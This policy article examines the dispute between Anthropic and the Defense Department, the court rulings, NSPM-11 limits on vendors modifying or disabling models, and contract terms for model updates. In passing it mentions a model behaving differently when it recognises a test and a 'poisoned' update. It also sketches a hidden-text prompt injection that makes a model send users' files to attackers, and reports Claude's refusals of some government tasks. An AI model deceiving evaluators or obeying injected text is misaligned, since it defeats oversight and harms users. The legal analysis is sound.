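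On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin observed that this second threat treated Anthropic as essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

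Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but allowed a six-month phase-out for "Agencies like the Department of War". About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop doing any business with Anthropic.

Many civilian agencies acted within days. GSA immediately suspended the models on its USAi platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on March 3, and Treasury staff had lost access to the models by the end of that week. On March 2, the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", work that an agency would ideally do long before a shutdown.

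A March 5 memorandum gave military offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Their department considered Claude a security risk but kept it for months, while civilian offices lost it over a weekend. GSA had suspended Claude without giving its own users a transition period. One week later, on March 6, it published its draft clause, which asked vendors to provide both versions of a model for 30 days.

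The dispute also affected companies that had built Claude into products they sold to the government. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warned contractors in March that government customers or prime contractors might direct them not to use Anthropic's products on covered contracts. A small supplier given that instruction would have to replace the model and test its product again, even though it had no part in the dispute.

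### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws, which define a supply-chain risk differently. The law at issue before Lin covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology.

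On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process, and that an open disagreement over contract terms did not make it a saboteur. She also relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot change a Claude model, shut it down or read what users type once the department or a contractor has installed it. Each new version is a separate model that replaces the old one, and the department and cloud companies test it before approving it for use.

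The department's explanation of the danger changed during the case. On March 17, Under Secretary Emil Michael said that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. A week later, he discussed only the risk from updates, and the department's lawyers later argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version.

Lin wrote that many suppliers of military software could try to hide unwanted functions in an update, and that the record contained no explanation of why the department's own tests would miss them. The tests might well miss them, because a model can behave differently when it recognizes a test. But if updates are the danger, the department needs more time to examine each one, and its 30-day target shortens the time available.

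The appeals court in Washington had also asked whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The firm thought the technical case for the exclusion would fail if the judges agreed with Lin about the facts.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Department of War's exclusion of Anthropic by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, relied on the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. He added that a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the department unsure that the model would work when needed. In his view, the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its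 opinions.

Lin had interpreted similar events more favourably to Anthropic. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had met refusals because it was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked questions about the overseas operation but did not try to stop it, and Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection.

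Both rulings can stand because they apply different laws. The department may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but Lin's ruling rejects the wider ban. She also said that agencies may still end their contracts with Anthropic by lawful means, so a vendor may lose government business even after a favorable ruling.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). CCIA, a technology trade association, made the related complaint that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a risk (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). On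 November 20, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). No later ruling has turned up.

If the September ruling survives, vendors will have to think harder about safety changes. A patch that makes a model refuse more requests could annoy a military customer, who could then cite the refusals as a reason to exclude the vendor.

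### The NSA loses Mythos 5

The NSA, part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's Mythos model in April even though the department had called the company a risk. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the military was expanding its use of Anthropic's tools while arguing in court that those tools threatened national security.

In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the administration restricted its export, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The same controls led Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone. One source told Defense One that the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements.

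An earlier version of a model is a useful fallback if the agency controls its own copy. A copy on government computers keeps running after the vendor withdraws its public service, but an agency that depends on the vendor's servers loses access. However, government staff have to maintain the copy, and its faults remain until they replace it.

An agency could also fall back on a model from another vendor. Nguyen and Horowitz both connect NSPM-11, the June memorandum on AI in national security, to the Anthropic dispute, and Nguyen describes bringing in several rivals quickly as the government's protection against relying on one. This works only if the agency has already authorized and tested the second model. The benefits office would need another 60 working days a year to mark the second model's answers, and it might have to rewrite its standing instructions. In late June, even an agency that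 used both Anthropic and OpenAI could not have counted on their newest models, because Anthropic had withdrawn two and OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group.

### Who may change a model under NSPM-11

Trump signed NSPM-11 one week before the export controls. Section 2(c) of the memorandum directs national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system their staff depend on, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. Nguyen calls this a demand for no "kill switches".

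The requirement covers what a vendor is able to do, whether or not it ever does it. A model on the government's own computers could meet it fairly easily, but an ordinary cloud service probably could not, because the company that runs the servers can always switch them off. A contract could forbid a shutdown, but the vendor would still be able to carry one out.

The memorandum also leaves unclear whether government approval would allow a vendor to disable a system or only to modify it. On the stricter reading, a vendor could not keep an emergency off switch for dangerous faults, even one that needed an official's permission. The other reading would allow a switch that the vendor and the government had to operate together. This second reading seems more sensible, since the memorandum also requires systems to be "controllable" and defines this as being able to monitor them and take corrective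 action.

Sections 2(a) and 4(a), by contrast, call for giving staff new models without delay. An agency can follow both policies when a vendor offers a new model well in advance, because staff can approve it before they switch. The policies conflict most when something has to change within hours.

### An urgent patch

Suppose a vendor discovers at 9 a.m. on Monday that text hidden in a document can make its model send a user's files to an attacker. By 1 p.m. it has a filter that blocks the attack but also rejects some harmless documents. It installs the filter for commercial customers at once.

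An intelligence agency uses the same service. The filter changes which documents the model will read, so it is arguably a material modification, for which the vendor needs approval under Section 2(c). If the responsible official takes until the following Monday to approve it, the agency's system stays open to the attack for a week. Meanwhile, attackers may work out the flaw by studying the commercial patch.

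The policy of acting without delay supports installing the filter at 1 p.m., but it is about access to new models and makes no exception for patches. If the vendor installs the filter without approval, the model might reject a document that analysts need during an operation, which Section 2(c) is meant to prevent.

A contract could solve most of this by giving approval in advance, since NSPM-11 does not require a separate decision for each change. The agency could agree to let the vendor install a filter against an active attack as long as the vendor immediately notifies a duty officer, describes the side effects and lets the agency remove the filter. The agency would know about the filter at 1 p.m. and would already have approved it. A civilian agency with GSA's June draft in its contract would be in a similar position, because the draft seems to let the vendor make emergency changes without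 the usual notice as long as it reports them.

Advance approval would not work for a fault in the model itself. The vendor might need weeks to train a replacement, and the agency would have to test it like any other new version because it could behave differently on unrelated tasks. In the meantime, the agency could stop the model from opening outside documents. If the model runs on government computers, the agency's staff have to install the replacement, so the agency is responsible for any delay at that stage.

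### Termination and waivers

Section 3(b) of NSPM-11 directs the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and other agency heads to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in Section 2. It also covers contracts in which such a company is only a subcontractor. A single emergency patch would not be a pattern, but regularly patching models without asking first might be. Regularly holding back new models might arguably be one too, since prompt access is also a Section 2 policy.

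Crowell & Moring describe the section as ordering termination for companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. That was probably the aim, but the text refers to a company's ability to prevent use. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on the department, and a written restriction alone does not clearly give a vendor that ability.

Section 3(b) allows termination for default or for convenience, as far as the law permits. If the government ends a contract for its own convenience, it generally pays for the work done and some of the vendor's costs of stopping. If it ends the contract for default, the vendor may have to pay the extra cost of a replacement, and the default can count against it in later bids. An agency can claim default only if the vendor breaches the contract, so vendors have reason to watch how agencies write the NSPM-11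 policies into their contracts.

Agency heads can grant waivers of up to one year when they need the company for national security. Reasons can include urgent operations, sharing intelligence about threats, and test and evaluation arrangements. The agency head must report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days and cannot delegate the task. NSPM-11 does not specify whether an agency can renew a waiver.

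A year would be a much better transition period than the 180 days military offices had for Claude, or the few days civilian offices had. The exception for testing is less attractive to vendors, because the government could cancel a company's sales contracts and still ask to evaluate its newest model.

### What vendors stand to lose

A developer that hands over an unreleased model exposes its weights, safeguards and launch plans. Federal law makes it a crime for government employees to disclose trade secrets without authorization, but a prosecution would not recover a stolen model. It is safest for the developer to keep the model on its own servers and let officials connect to it. However, the developer could then see the test questions, which the government often wants to keep secret. A trusted cloud company can solve this by hosting the model and hiding the questions from the developer.

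Early cooperation also gives a vendor little protection against other parts of the government. According to the Northern District of California, Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos before anyone outside the company could use it, and later gave government partners access. At the same time, the Department of War was defending its exclusion of Anthropic in court. The D.C. Circuit had declined in April to suspend the exclusion and described the company's potential loss as "relatively contained". Anthropic submitted evidence in California that the full set of measures, including the ban on contractors, could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, compared with the $200 million that its agreement with the department was worth at most.

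A vendor that promises to deliver future versions on time takes on a risk that grows with each release. Suppose it signs a two-year contract to deliver every new version within 30 days, and releases about 12, one every 60 days. If it has a 95% chance of meeting each deadline, and delays are independent, it has a 54% chance of meeting all 12. The vendor should therefore promise a reasonable average or negotiate exceptions rather than promise never to be late.

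Missing a deadline is normally a breach of contract, not fraud. But a company that knowingly misleads the government to get paid can be liable under the False Claims Act for three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. Employees can sue on the government's behalf for a share of the money. A vendor that promised 30-day delivery to win a contract, knowing it needed 60 days, would risk this liability.

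Resellers are in a more awkward position because they may not know which model they are selling. Suppose a reseller bills an agency $200,000 a month for a developer's newest model, but the developer has redirected the product name to a cheaper one. A reseller with no reason to suspect this has not committed fraud. If its engineers notice and it sends the same invoice for three more months, the government could claim up to $1.8 million plus penalties, assuming a court considered the cheaper service worthless. A court that counted only the difference in value would award less. The supplier attestations in GSA's June draft would help an honest reseller show that it had checked, though the attestations themselves could be false.

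Vendors may also have to pay for removing a model. Under Trump's 2025 order on political neutrality, a vendor that breaks the neutrality terms gets a reasonable time to fix the problem. If it doesn't and the agency ends the contract for that reason, the agency is to charge it the decommissioning costs. The order doesn't cap these costs, so if they include moving data and testing a replacement, a small reseller could owe more than it earned from the contract.

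### What a workable term would specify

A contract could settle many of these disputes in advance. The table lists the terms it should include, who would benefit from them, and how far current policies and GSA's proposed clause already cover them.

| What to specify | Who gains | Existing or proposed terms |
|---|---|---|
| The event that starts the clock | Both | Hegseth's memorandum uses public release without defining it. GSA counts back from the old version's replacement. |
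| The version covered | Mainly the agency | Partly covered. GSA's June draft defines a material change for notice, but not for the overlap. |
| The test environment | Mainly the agency | Partly covered. GSA's March draft allows tests on the system as the agency uses it. |
| Who may see the results | Both | Partly covered. GSA's March draft lets agencies share their results with vendors. The June order does not provide for sharing evaluators' results with buyers. |
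| The right to reject a version | The agency | Only the general right to reject products that do not conform to the contract. |
| A fallback version | The agency | Partly covered. GSA asks for reasonable efforts to provide 15 or 30 days of overlap. |
| Emergency patches | Both | GSA's June draft covers them. NSPM-11 has no specific exception. |
| Relief for safety delays | The vendor, and the agency if the fault is real | No published term found. |

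The best starting point is the day the agency can use the exact version in its own cloud service. Counting from public release makes the agency bear delays it cannot control, such as the 62 days GPT-5.6 took to reach Microsoft's government cloud. The vendor would still need a separate deadline for making the model available in the agency's service, because otherwise it could delay indefinitely.

The right to reject a new version does little to protect an agency if the vendor can still retire the old one. The contract could require the vendor to keep the old version available for 60 days after a rejection, or until a corrected version passes. The vendor would need to charge for this, and an agency that uses a model only to draft internal memos may reasonably decide not to pay.

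Vendors would be more willing to accept these duties if they got something in return, such as a pause in the delivery deadline when there are serious faults and advance approval for emergency patches. The agency would wait longer for delivery but have a working model in the meantime.

A contract with a vendor cannot stop the President or the Commerce Department from cutting off a model, but it can settle who pays. For example, it can end the agency's charges on the day access stops and excuse the vendor from its delivery deadlines. To keep working, the agency would need another model that its staff had already tested.
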